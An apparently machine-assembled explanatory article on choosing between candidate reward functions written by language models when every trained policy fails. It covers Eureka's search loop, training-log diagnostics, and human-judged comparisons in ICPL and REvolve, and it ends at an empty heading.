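# Choosing between reward functions by having people or language models judge failed attempts

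## When no candidate reward succeeds

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. The code that computes the reward is the reward function. For decades people wrote that code by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have given much of the work to large language models. The model writes several candidate reward functions, the learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and in the next round the model tries to improve the candidate whose policy did the task best.

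Comparing candidate reward functions by success rate only works if at least one of the trained policies sometimes completes the task. If they all fail every time, the candidates tie at zero, and a person or a language model may have to look at the failed attempts and pick the most promising.

Failure of this kind is common because the obvious reward is usually sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only when it succeeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares reward-writing systems on a common benchmark, gives the example of a robot arm that has to lift a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. A recording of one attempt is called a rollout. The obvious reward is 1 if the hold succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. An arm that starts out moving at random may never lift the cube, in which case every episode returns 0 and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.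 In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. With the final reward alone, agents reached the goal in 2.3% of episodes.

The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate behaviour such as reaching the cube, lifting it and holding on. With shaping code that a language model wrote and then revised after short trial runs, success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%. But an agent may learn to collect the intermediate points and never finish. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ(s) scores how promising s is and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Most shaping in practice, including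 the code in Wang and colleagues' experiments, doesn't have this form and carries no such guarantee.

### The reward design problem

So there are two scores in play, the one the agent learns from and the one the designer cares about. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adopt a definition from Satinder Singh and colleagues that keeps them apart. A reward design problem has four parts:

- a world model M, made up of the possible states, the possible actions and the rules by which actions change states;
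- a space of reward functions to choose from;
- a learning algorithm A_M, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained on it;
- a task success measure F, which gives any policy a single number for how well it does the task. The papers call it fitness.

The aim is the reward whose trained policy scores highest on the task:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A_M(R))]

The E stands for an average over the randomness in training, since training on the same reward twice can produce two different policies. R doesn't have to resemble F, so a strange-looking reward is fine if the policy trained on it lifts the cube.

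Li, Tan and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Scripted Search* that the only way to find F for an untried reward function is to train a policy on it and test that policy. They estimate that one such evaluation takes hours for robotic control tasks and a full search takes hundreds of hours, so a wasted round takes up a lot of time.

Whether a whole round can tie at zero depends on the form of F. Ma and colleagues used 29 simulated tasks. On some of them F is a graded measure, such as how long a pole stays balanced or how far a four-legged robot runs, so ties are unlikely. On 19 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, F is yes or no. In one catching task, for example, it equals 1 if the object comes within 0.03 units of its target and 0 otherwise. A policy that gets the object within 0.04 units and a policy that drops it immediately both score 0, so both rollouts count as failed. The remaining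 manipulation task has two blocks to push, and F gives half credit if only the left one arrives.

### Eureka's search loop

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, is the model for most later ones. Its published algorithm runs as follows.

1. It starts from a description of the task in words, the source code of the simulated environment, a language model that writes code, the measure F and a prompt. Two settings fix the size of the search: the number of rounds N and the number of candidates per round K. Ma and colleagues used N = 5 and K = 16, and ran the whole search five times per task.
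2. The language model writes K candidate rewards, R_1 to R_K, independently and from the same prompt.
3. The computer scores each one: s_k = F(R_k). That short expression hides nearly all the cost, because it means training a policy on R_k and then testing the policy. Each candidate gets one training run.
4. The algorithm finds the candidate with the highest score, the argmax, and adds it to the prompt along with a reward reflection, a text summary of how training went. Only this candidate and its summary stay in the prompt for the next round.
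5. If the winner's score is strictly higher than the best score so far, the winner becomes the stored reward.
6. After N rounds the algorithm returns the stored reward.

In an ordinary round, the candidates' success rates differ enough for the argmax to pick a winner. In one round from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for a robot arm pressing a button, the eight candidates ranged from 0% to 89% success. Carrying a winner forward also seems to help. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates gave better rewards than a single round of 32 on both of their sets of tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* split 16 candidates across rounds in different ways, and the split made no difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst. Feedback from a chosen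 candidate therefore helps mainly on tasks that the first attempts don't already solve, which are also the tasks where every candidate in a round is most likely to score 0%.

### A round of zeros

If all sixteen scores are zero, every candidate ties for the maximum, but step 4 must pick one. The published algorithm has no rule for ties, so the choice depends on the programmer's argmax function, which commonly takes the first item in the list. For example, Scorio, a software library for choosing the best of several scored answers, breaks ties by taking the lowest index. A random draw would be no worse, because the language model generated the candidates independently from one prompt, and their order therefore carries no information about their quality.

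The search continues by putting the arbitrary winner into the prompt and dropping the other fifteen candidates, including any that came close to succeeding. Discarding on this scale is normal in such systems. Li and colleagues studied a different search method, which grows a tree of candidates, and found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in any later prompt. This is a defensible way to save space when scores differ, but when every candidate ties at zero, the search discards candidates without having compared them.

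Step 5 stores a round's winner only if its score is strictly greater than the best so far, but the published algorithm doesn't give a starting value for that best score. If it starts at zero, a round of zeros stores nothing. If it starts lower, the first round's arbitrary winner is stored and stays, since later zeros can't beat it. After five rounds of zeros, Eureka would return either nothing or a reward chosen by its position in the list.

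Ma and colleagues did anticipate that a single candidate might fail. The first piece of advice in their reflection prompt tells the language model that if success rates are always near zero, it must rewrite the entire reward function. This makes sense when the candidate in the prompt was selected by accident, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to add a judge. Suppose a person carefully watches sixteen failed policies and picks the best. The original prompt would still tell the language model to discard that policy's reward function, and the model would use it only as an example of what failed. A judge can help much more if this instruction is changed too.

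Cardenoso (2025) found that automated reward design varies a great deal from one attempt to the next and that the average candidate fails. If each candidate independently had an 80% chance of scoring zero, every candidate would fail in about 3% of rounds with 16 candidates, about 17% of rounds with 8, and 64% of rounds with 2. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used two candidates per round in its version of Eureka, to match the training allowance of the methods it was comparing.

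It is also too generous to assume that the candidates are independent. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examined candidates from a single Eureka round and found pairs that were the same reward in different words. In one pair, for a four-legged robot, the main term was named "forward_velocity_reward" in one candidate and "velocity_reward" in the other, but the logic was identical. Sixteen failures may therefore be a few distinct ideas that each failed several times. If two tied candidates are the same reward, a judge who prefers one is responding to differences caused by luck in training.

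A more graded F could avoid all this. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, recommends rewarding partial success and avoiding binary outcomes. This is the better option where a trustworthy measure of partial success exists. But someone has to write that measure, and deciding how much credit a half-lifted cube should get is the same kind of problem as writing a shaped reward and can go wrong in the same ways.

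### Measured zero and true zero

A score of zero is a fairly coarse measurement, because a policy that occasionally succeeds can also get it. If each of the 16 policies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per episode and is tested for 100 episodes, the probability that all 1,600 episodes fail is 0.999^1600, or about 0.20. About one such round in five would therefore give every policy a score of zero, even though each can succeed.

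The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the success rate after 1,600 failures. If the sixteen policies share one success rate p, setting (1 − p)^1600 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0019, so the rate is below about 0.002 with 95% confidence.

That sounds close to zero, but it assumes that all sixteen candidates share one success rate, which is the wrong assumption for choosing between them. The failures limit, roughly, the sum of the sixteen success rates to about 0.03. That sum could be spread evenly, or it could belong to one candidate that succeeds in nearly 3% of its episodes while the other fifteen never succeed. That candidate would be the clear winner, but 100 episodes are too few to find it reliably, because a policy with a 2% success rate fails 100 times in a row about 13% of the time.

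The obvious first response is to run more test episodes. About 150 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a policy that succeeds 2% of the time, and about 3,000 give the same chance for a policy that succeeds 0.1% of the time. In simulation, this takes little compute compared with training, which Li and colleagues identify as the most compute-intensive part of the search. It makes little sense to ask a judge to choose between candidates if a few thousand more test episodes would separate them.

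More test episodes only improve the estimate for one trained policy, though. Each candidate reward gets a single training run, so the resulting policy may be unusually good or bad for that reward. How much this matters depends on the task. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in success came from the reward code and how much came from chance in training. On DoorKey-8×8 the standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points for the code and 0.3 for training, so one run is strong evidence about a reward there. In their continuous-control tasks, with simulated arms and running robots, training luck and unexplained variation accounted for the larger share. A zero from one run is much weaker evidence against a reward in that setting, which is where Eureka works.

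Whether a reward succeeds also depends on how the policy is trained. Ma and colleagues wanted a simulated hand to spin a pen by repeatedly moving it through a fixed sequence of poses. A policy trained from scratch on a Eureka reward could not complete a single cycle. Another policy first practised an easier version of the task, moving the pen to random poses, then continued with the same reward on the full sequence and spun the pen for many cycles. Counting cycles after training from scratch would therefore have given this reward a score of zero.

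### What a judge has to answer

A judge is a person or a model that compares or scores rollouts in place of F. In an all-zero round the judge can't be asked which policy does the task best, since none of them does it. The useful question is a forecast: which candidate is nearest to producing success after revision or more training? For revision, one can write the quantity to forecast as

V(R_k) = the probability that at least one candidate in the next round scores above zero, if the language model starts from R_k

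and for more training as the probability that the policy trained on R_k scores above zero after a stated number of further steps.

If V is about the same for every candidate, judging them doesn't help, and the evidence that revision beats a fresh start is mixed. On KeyCorridor, another grid world, Wang and colleagues raised success from 31.2% with a single draft of the reward to 86.7% with up to three rounds of revision. But the revised rewards also had better instructions. When the single drafts got the same instructions, across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing several fresh candidates with the same number of model calls was also competitive with revision. These experiments did not start from rounds in which every candidate had failed, so they don't show how much a good choice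 helps in that case, but they do give reason not to assume that it helps a lot.

The right answer to the forecasting question can be the policy that looks worse on video. In the example of the arm and the cube, one policy moves its gripper smoothly to the cube and hovers beside it until time runs out. Another swipes at the cube, knocks it over, and occasionally raises it slightly before dropping it. The first looks better, but suppose its reward gives points at every step for being near the cube and nothing for lifting it. Then the policy has learned to hover, and further training will make the hovering steadier. (Wang and colleagues note that repeated bonuses of this sort can even favour policies that put off finishing.) If the second reward includes a term for height and the arm was still improving when its training budget ran out, the second policy is the better bet for more training.

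If the chosen reward will be revised, the first candidate may again be the better choice. Its policy already reaches the cube, and its reward may need only one more term, for lifting. The second reward may have several terms that conflict. The videos are the same whether or not the reward will be revised, so a judge needs to know what will happen to the chosen candidate next, and probably needs to see the reward code and training record as well.

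## Reading the training record of a failed run

The training record is the easiest evidence to get about each failed candidate, because it already exists when the round ends, before anyone watches a rollout. The computer has to calculate the reward at every step of training, and storing some of those values adds almost no work.

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues make the record readable by having the language model list each reward's components separately as well as add them up. A reward for lifting a cube might have one component for the distance to the cube and another for the cube's height. At regular intervals during training, the system logs the average value of every component, along with F and the episode length. The reward reflection is a text summary of these numbers that gives about ten readings of each quantity, plus its maximum, mean and minimum.

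The prompt that contains the reflection also includes advice on how to read it. If success stays near zero, the language model should rewrite the whole reward function. If a component's values are nearly identical throughout, the learning algorithm can't optimise it as written, so the model should change its scale, rewrite it or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it.

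### From the numbers to an edit

One of the examples that Ma and colleagues print concerns a simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible. An earlier version of its reward had a component named "track_reward" that read zero throughout training, so the model deleted it. The new version was e^v + e^h, where v is the forward speed and h is the height of the torso. Four of the ten readings from its training run were:

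| Logged quantity | 1st reading | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Height component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task success measure F | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Episode length | 32 | 124 | 135 | 136 |

The height component barely moved, and by the end the speed component was about 62 times as large, so both rules apply. The model then divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for energetic movements. At the final speed and height, the division reduces the two components from 204 and 3.3 to about 2.9 and 1.1. Before the edit, a small gain in speed added about 62 times as much reward as a numerically equal gain in height, and afterward it added about five times as much. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

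The edit is sensible, but the example can't show which change helped, because the model made several at once and each score comes from a single training run. The diagnosis may also be wrong. A height component of 3.27 means the torso was about 1.2 metres off the ground, and it was already at that height at the first reading. Perhaps the algorithm couldn't optimise the component, or the robot was upright from the start and the component had no room to improve.

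A second example is much closer to a failure than that one, in which the robot was already running. Two robot hands have to bring a kettle to a bucket, and F counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. The starting reward, written by a person, subtracts the distance between each hand's fingers and the handle that hand should hold, and adds a bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket. The bonus applies only when each hand's summed finger distance is below 0.7. In training, the right hand's distance settled at about 0.4 and the left hand's at about 0.85. The bonus stayed around zero and was sometimes negative. The success rate was 0.00 at all ten checkpoints and never rose above 0.01.

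Read alongside the code, these numbers point to a specific fault. Within range, the bonus is 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance from the spout to the bucket. If d is more than 0.25, the bonus is negative, so an agent can lose reward by bringing its second hand into range. Under such a rule, one would expect the left hand to stop just outside the range.

The model changed the bonus to 1 − 2d, which is positive at distances below 0.5. It also multiplied the bonus by five and reduced the influence of the hand distances. The revised reward reached 91% success. The model's written explanation mentions that the bonus was small but not that it could punish progress, so the model may have fixed the fault without identifying it. It also kept all three components despite the instruction to rewrite the whole reward.

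The kettle example shows that a record with almost no success can contain enough information to guide a repair. But the record wasn't needed for ranking. The 91% reward was chosen from that round's revisions using F, which was possible because at least one of them worked. Ma and colleagues also report an 11% success rate for the original reward, so the run behind this record was probably unlucky.

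### How much the component values add

To measure what the component values contribute, Ma and colleagues removed them from the prompt and left only the readings of F. They ran this version on nine tasks from the Isaac set, which includes the humanoid. They normalised scores so that a policy trained directly on F gets 0 and a policy trained on a human expert's reward gets 1. The average normalised score fell by 28.6%. It fell more on tasks with many state variables, where a reward has more parts that can go wrong.

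Both versions still used F, which determined the winner of every round, and its values stayed in the prompt. On eight of the nine tasks, F is also graded, not just pass or fail, so candidates seldom tie. The experiment therefore measures how much the components add to a working success measure, but it doesn't estimate their effect in a round where F is always zero. That effect could be larger, because the components would be the only numbers that vary, or smaller, because nothing would connect those numbers to success.

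### Different failures with the same numbers

A component like "track_reward" may read zero from start to finish because the agent never did the thing that earns the points, or because the code contains a condition that can never be true. Wang and colleagues found that misunderstandings of the environment's code were one of the two common faults in rewards that a language model drafted from a basic prompt. In their grid worlds, for example, each action has a number, and the model sometimes used the wrong one. A bug like this is fixed by correcting the code, whereas an agent that never gets far enough needs a reward for an easier intermediate step. Both problems can produce identical records, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

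Flat components are ambiguous too. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and the reward's only component measures how close the object is to the target. The component reached 0.31 by the second reading and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. Over the same period, the number of consecutive successes climbed from under one to almost nine. This is probably because the simulator sets a new target as soon as the hand reaches the old one, so the average distance to the current target needn't shrink as the hand improves. Without F, a reader who followed the prompt's rule would have rescaled or deleted a component that was working.

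A component's name can be misleading. In the next edit to that reward, the model added an "angular_velocity_penalty", which it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For a speed w above 5, the code subtracts e^(−10(w − 5)). This is greatest just above 5 and has shrunk to less than 1% of that size by 5.5, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. In the next training record, the penalty would be close to zero whether the hand turned the object gently or spun it very fast, and a judge who saw only the name and the number would conclude that the hand was gentle in both cases.

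### Candidates graded on their own terms

Even a component that climbs steadily shows only that the policy got better at that component. For the robot arm that hovers beside the cube, the distance component would improve quickly and stay high. Each candidate reward has its own components, so a judge who compares their records is partly grading each candidate by its own criteria, which favours rewards that are easy to satisfy. A reward with one easy component can come close to its maximum, while a reward that also has a component for the difficult last step shows that component flat at zero, although the second reward may be the better starting point.

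The scales also differ, so a judge can't assume the run with the higher number is better. The same running speed scores 204 under the humanoid's old reward and 2.9 under the revised one.

A partial remedy is to log the same physical quantities for every candidate, whatever its reward contains. For the kettle task, these might be the distance from each hand to its handle and from the spout to the bucket. This requires no retraining, because each saved policy can run for a few more episodes to collect the measurements.

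Another of Ma and colleagues' examples suggests that such measurements can predict later success. In a task where one hand throws an object to the other, the training record happened to include the raw distance between the object and its target. The average distance fell from 0.41 to about 0.26 before the first successes, which came around the middle of training. If training had stopped just before then, F would have been zero, but the distance would have shown progress.

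The same record also shows that average distance can miss a large drop in success. Later in the run, success fell from 25% to 3% while the average distance stayed between 0.21 and 0.23. A success in this run requires a distance below 0.03, but an average of 0.21 can come from a few clean catches among many drops or from throws that all land moderately far away, and someone still has to decide which distances matter.

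### Short trial runs with a written diagnosis

Wang and colleagues give the language model a much shorter record and add an interpretation of it. Their system starts with one reward function and trains a policy on it for 500 episodes in a grid world, where full training takes 3,000. It then computes the success rate and the average total reward per episode from this trial run. If the success rate has reached 95%, revision stops. Otherwise, the model receives its own code, the two numbers, any warnings they trigger and a fixed list of common mistakes, and it writes a new version. After at most three revisions, the system runs full training from scratch with the final version.

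There are three warnings:

- **Reward hacking**, when the average reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%. The agent is probably collecting points without doing the task. In one case the reward gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
- **Shaping too weak**, when the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1.
- **Plateau**, when success is between 10% and 70% and has improved by less than 5 percentage points. This check requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it never fired in the 500-episode trial runs.

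Wang and colleagues compared the whole procedure with training on the final reward alone, a single draft from the model, and a reward written by hand. Each figure below is the average success rate over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Grid world | No shaping | Single draft | Up to three revisions | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
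| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The control experiments suggest that the KeyCorridor result is weak evidence for diagnosis from the training record. When the model received the two numbers without the warnings or the list of mistakes, success was 11.5%, about the same as with no shaping. Adding the fixed list brought success to 70.7%. Adding the warnings as well raised it by another 16 points, but with ten repetitions a gap of that size could easily be chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from general advice about writing rewards, which is the same whatever the record contains. These experiments don't count against Eureka's longer record, because ten readings of every component give a model far more information than two numbers.

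The 86.7% is also at the high end of the procedure's results. Later batches on KeyCorridor with the same default settings averaged between 35% and 71%, with three to five repetitions each. In one comparison, lengthening the trial runs from 500 to 800 episodes raised average success from 40% to 100%. A longer record is plausibly more reliable, but three repetitions per setting are weak evidence on a task this variable.

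On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava to its goal, revision did worse than no shaping. Wang and colleagues didn't test why, but their results narrow down the cause. Agents already succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without shaping, so they had little need for extra reward. The hand-crafted reward did about as well, so shaping itself isn't harmful there. The problem was the code the language model wrote. Single drafts lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, and the full procedure recovered 16 of those points.

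The model couldn't close the remaining gap by abandoning shaping, because the procedure never tests the unshaped reward. It may also have had little diagnostic information, since neither of the active warnings can appear when success is between 20% and 95%. In that range, the model has to revise its code using only the two numbers and the general list. In FourRooms, too, the best result came from no shaping. Including the unshaped reward among the candidates would be an easy precaution.

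### When a trial run has no successes

A trial run with no successes doesn't stop this procedure, because the procedure never has to choose between candidates that all scored zero. It works on one reward at a time, and each new version replaces the previous one. As a result, the published algorithm gives full training to the final version, even if an earlier one did better in its trial run.

Wang and colleagues print only one sequence of revisions in detail, for DoorKey-8×8. The first trial run already had 29% success, and the next two had 67% and 78%. Revision didn't help on BlockedUnlockPickup or MultiRoom-N6, the tasks closest to total failure. Final success on both stayed below 1% under every method, so the trial runs shown to the model can have included few successes, if any.

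When the success rate is zero, the warning depends only on the average reward. An average below 0.1 triggers a warning that the model's shaping is too weak, an average above 0.5 triggers a warning that the agent is reward hacking, and anything in between triggers no warning. This rule failed on two simulated running robots whose tasks have no definition of success. Their success rate was always zero, however well they ran, while the average reward was around 2,000. The reward-hacking warning therefore appeared after every trial run, and the model responded by removing useful components. Wang and colleagues then replaced the warning with a comparison between the first and second halves of the trial run. The false alarms stopped, but the final running scores were no better than those from a single draft.

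Whether a run crosses the thresholds also depends on the size of the bonuses, which the language model chooses. The first draft in the DoorKey example gives 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. Leaving aside its smaller terms, an agent that does both and never finds the goal averages 0.45 and triggers no warning. In a later revision the model raised the bonuses for such milestones to 0.5. The same behaviour then averages 1.0 and triggers a warning that the agent is reward hacking. An agent that earns 0.02 per forward step and takes 50 steps in circles also averages 1.0. Anyone who watched the rollouts would see that the first agent had done two-thirds of the task and the second none of it, but both would produce the same two numbers and the same warning.

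## Asking people to compare failed attempts

The obvious way to tell such failures apart is to watch the rollouts. Some reward-writing systems show people videos of the trained policies and use their answers in place of F.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only one person and a few choices per round. The name stands for In-Context Preference Learning, where "in-context" means that the person's choices go into the language model's prompt and the model itself stays unchanged. A search has five rounds, and each round goes as follows.

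1. The language model writes six candidate rewards and replaces any that don't run as code.
2. The learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate, and the computer renders a video of each trained policy.
3. A person watches the six videos, compares them with the task description, and enters the numbers of the best and the worst.
4. Both rewards go into the next prompt, one as a good example and the other as a bad one. Each comes with its code and the values of its components during training.
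5. The prompt also includes the component values of earlier winners, and another language model's description of how each winner's code differs from the previous winner's.

After the fifth round, the person picks an overall winner from the five round winners.

The language model never receives F. It is instructed to modify the good example and not to build on the bad one. The rest of the advice closely follows Eureka's but omits the rule about rewriting the entire reward when success stays near zero. This makes ICPL better suited to an all-zero round, because the language model will build on the failure the person chose.

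Yu and colleagues measure human effort in comparisons between two videos. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons, and finding the worst of the remainder takes K − 2. Over N rounds that makes N(2K − 3), and choosing among the N round winners adds N − 1. The total simplifies to

Q = (K − 1) × 2N − 1

With K = 6 and N = 5, Q is 5 × 10 − 1 = 49. The volunteers made 11 choices rather than answering 49 separate questions. They picked a best and a worst in each round, then the overall winner.

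### How much people's choices helped

Yu and colleagues first ran ICPL with simulated preferences, which means that the candidates with the highest and lowest F automatically became the good and bad examples. They then recruited five volunteers, none of whom had experience with the tasks, for trials on five tasks. Each trial lasted two or three days, because every round had to wait for training. The baseline in both cases is unguided sampling, in which the language model writes the same number of candidates, 30, and gets no feedback. In the journal version of *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report these scores and gains, where a higher score is better:

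| Task | Unguided | Simulated preferences | Real people | Gain, simulated | Gain, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 | −0.0195 | −0.0183 | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.350 | 12.040 | 11.142 | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 8.306 | 9.227 | 8.392 | 11.1% | 1.04% |
| ShadowHand | 9.476 | 13.231 | 10.740 | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| AllegroHand | 23.876 | 25.030 | 24.134 | 4.83% | 1.08% |
| Average | | | | 27.4% | 18.4% |

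The averages depend heavily on the quadcopter, a small drone that has to hover at a fixed point. Its F is minus the distance to that point, so ending up 0.018 units away instead of 0.041 counts as a 55% gain. The standard deviation is about 0.3, more than ten times that difference. Without the quadcopter, the average gain is about 21% with simulated preferences and 9% with people. (The five gains for people also average 18.0%, slightly below the printed 18.4%.)

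These scores are a poor guide to how well the volunteers chose, because F was used to select which results to report. With simulated preferences, the reported score is the highest F from any round in five repeats of the search. With people, the volunteer picked the winner of each round and the overall winner of each repeat, but the reported score is still the highest F among the repeats. A volunteer could choose badly in most repeats, and the table would show only the one that went well.

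The language models also differed, as the trials with people used GPT-4o and the simulated ones used an older GPT-4. The unguided scores are identical in both comparisons, so they appear to come from the older model, and the newer model may account for some of the 18.4%. But the comparison puts the volunteers at a disadvantage in one way, because they had to choose their overall winner by eye, whereas the best of the 30 unguided candidates was chosen using F.

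Yu and colleagues compare ICPL with three methods that start with no information about the task and train a separate model to predict which behaviour people prefer. On the Humanoid task with simulated preferences, the best of the three scored 3.67 after 49 comparisons and 6.16 after 15,000, while ICPL scored 9.23 after 49. But unguided sampling scored 8.31 without any comparisons, so most of ICPL's lead on that task comes from the language model's existing ability to write rewards.

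One trial on Humanoid, the running task, shows more directly how a person chooses. The six first-round policies scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, but the volunteer couldn't see the scores. The volunteer ruled out the two lowest scorers because their robots mostly spun around, then timed how quickly each of the other four robots left the picture and correctly judged two of them to be slower. The remaining two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.52. That was better than the 2.75 a random pick would have averaged, but below the best policy's 5.94.

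The volunteer again failed to pick the top scorer in round four. The scores of the selected rewards still rose to 6.98 by round five, which suggests that the search can improve despite some mistakes. The 8.39 in the table is well above this, so it must come from another trial.

In this trial, the volunteer was good at recognising policies that had gone badly wrong but less good at ranking the ones that worked. If all six robots had been spinning, recognising failure would not have helped the volunteer rank them. The two hand tasks have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues note that viewers could judge performance by how often a new target orientation appeared, but in a round without successes the target would never change.

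No trial with people tested this. On all five tasks, F gives graded scores rather than a pass or fail, and the Humanoid scores show policies that partly worked. The only pass-or-fail task in the set, opening a cabinet, was left out as too easy because the language model could write a correct reward without feedback. The simulated trials don't test it either, because they use F as the judge. In a round where every attempt scored zero, F would have no more basis for choosing than Eureka does.

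In another task, a four-legged robot called Anymal has to follow randomly chosen commands for its speed and turning rate. Yu and colleagues left this task out because viewers couldn't tell from video whether the robot was obeying the commands. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because viewers who can't see what the task requires can only guess. An on-screen arrow showing the commanded direction might have helped, much as the hand videos display the target orientation next to the object.

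### Choosing a jump that stayed on the ground

Yu and colleagues also tried to make a simulated humanoid jump like a human, a task that has no F. The most common result was what they call a leg-lift jump. The robot raises one leg to lift its centre of mass, pushes off with the other, and then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. The robot does leave the ground, so this jump would pass a simple height test.

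In the first round of one trial, the volunteer passed over a video of a leg-lift jump and chose one in which the robot seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping, much as a person does. The reward function behind the first chosen video had four components, for upward movement, staying in place, low contact force and the position of the leg joints. Later rounds kept all four and mostly adjusted how sharply each one responded.

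This comes closest to the forecast that an all-zero round requires. The volunteer preferred a failed attempt because it looked like a better start, and it did lead to a better jump. Yu and colleagues observe that leg-lift candidates improved little in later rounds, but they don't report a controlled comparison. Only two volunteers worked on the task, and at least one robot had left the ground, so the round wasn't all failures.

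Another 20 volunteers then compared ICPL's final robot with the best of 180 unguided candidates, and 17 preferred ICPL's. This is strong evidence that ICPL's robot jumps more like a human than the other one does, but the vote compared only one robot from each method, so it can't show how often people would prefer ICPL's robots.

### Written corrections

A person can also describe what went wrong instead of choosing between attempts. Ma and colleagues tested a version of Eureka with one candidate reward per round. A person writes, in everyday language, what the robot should do differently, and this text replaces the automatic reward reflection. As in Wang and colleagues' procedure, ties can't occur because there is only one candidate, but the search has no alternative if that candidate is a poor place to start.

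Ma and colleagues used this method to teach the simulated humanoid to run. They then showed 20 students from outside the project videos of this humanoid and the best one from ordinary Eureka, in random order. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with written feedback, although it ran a bit slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, as requested in the feedback.

Both robots could run, so the students weren't judging failures, but their preference shows that people and F can disagree even about policies that work. F measures forward speed in this task, and the students evidently cared about something else too. Their choice is better if the designer also wants a stable gait, which F leaves out, but wrong if only speed matters. This disagreement could matter more among failed attempts, because people may favour natural-looking movement and no attempt succeeds at the task to outweigh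 that preference.

### Ratings from a group of people

For *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) collected both comparisons and comments, and from more people. Their main task was to drive a simulated car through a neighbourhood for 1,000 steps without crashing or speeding. The other two tasks were humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand.

Each search had seven rounds of 16 candidate rewards. In every round, ten people each compared 20 pairs of video clips, making 200 comparisons per round and 1,400 per search. The clips were about 30 to 40 seconds long, and people could declare a tie. They also ticked boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were satisfactory or needed improvement, and a template turned the ticks into sentences for the language model.

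Hazra and colleagues convert the comparisons into scores with the Elo system, which chess players use. Every candidate starts at 1500. If A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two new candidates are compared and one wins, the winner's rating rises to 1516 and the loser's falls to 1484.

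Elo ratings are relative. If all 16 cars crashed within seconds, their ratings would still spread out around 1500, and you couldn't tell from them that none of the cars could drive. People therefore also compared candidates from different rounds, which can at least show whether the latest failures are better than the earlier ones. Hazra and colleagues prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because, when most early policies are poor and later ones are good, people have to keep adjusting what each mark means.

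The ratings also affect the search less drastically than a choice in Eureka or ICPL. REvolve divides its rewards into groups and keeps a new reward if its rating is at least as high as its group's average. The language model then changes one component of a surviving reward or combines two rewards. So a promising candidate that people rank second can stay in the search.

To see what people contributed, Hazra and colleagues ran an automatic version that selects rewards with a hand-written F and gives the language model training statistics instead of comments. The version with people scored higher on that same F in all three tasks. New viewers also preferred it, giving it a final Elo lead of 46 points for driving, 72 for the humanoid and 70 for the hand, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% to 60% of comparisons. The lead is modest, and the search results come from only two random seeds.

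The two versions differ in how they choose rewards and in what the language model reads, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The comments seem the more likely cause. The automatic version selected candidates by F, the same score Hazra and colleagues used for the comparison, and it would be odd if people were better than F itself at picking candidates that score well on it. Hazra and colleagues also suggest that the automatic feedback was too sparse to help much in the humanoid and hand tasks.

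REvolve mentions that many policies underperform in the early rounds, but not that every policy in a round fails. Total failure did come up in a later test, when policies were retrained in a simulated environment with heavier traffic. Out of 1,000 steps, the cars lasted an average of 135 with REvolve's reward, 99 with Eureka's and 71 with an expert's. A typical drive under any of these rewards would score zero if passing required all 1,000 steps, but the number of steps still separates the rewards. However, this test used finished rewards, and the search didn't use people to choose between those drives.

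### Choosing what to ask

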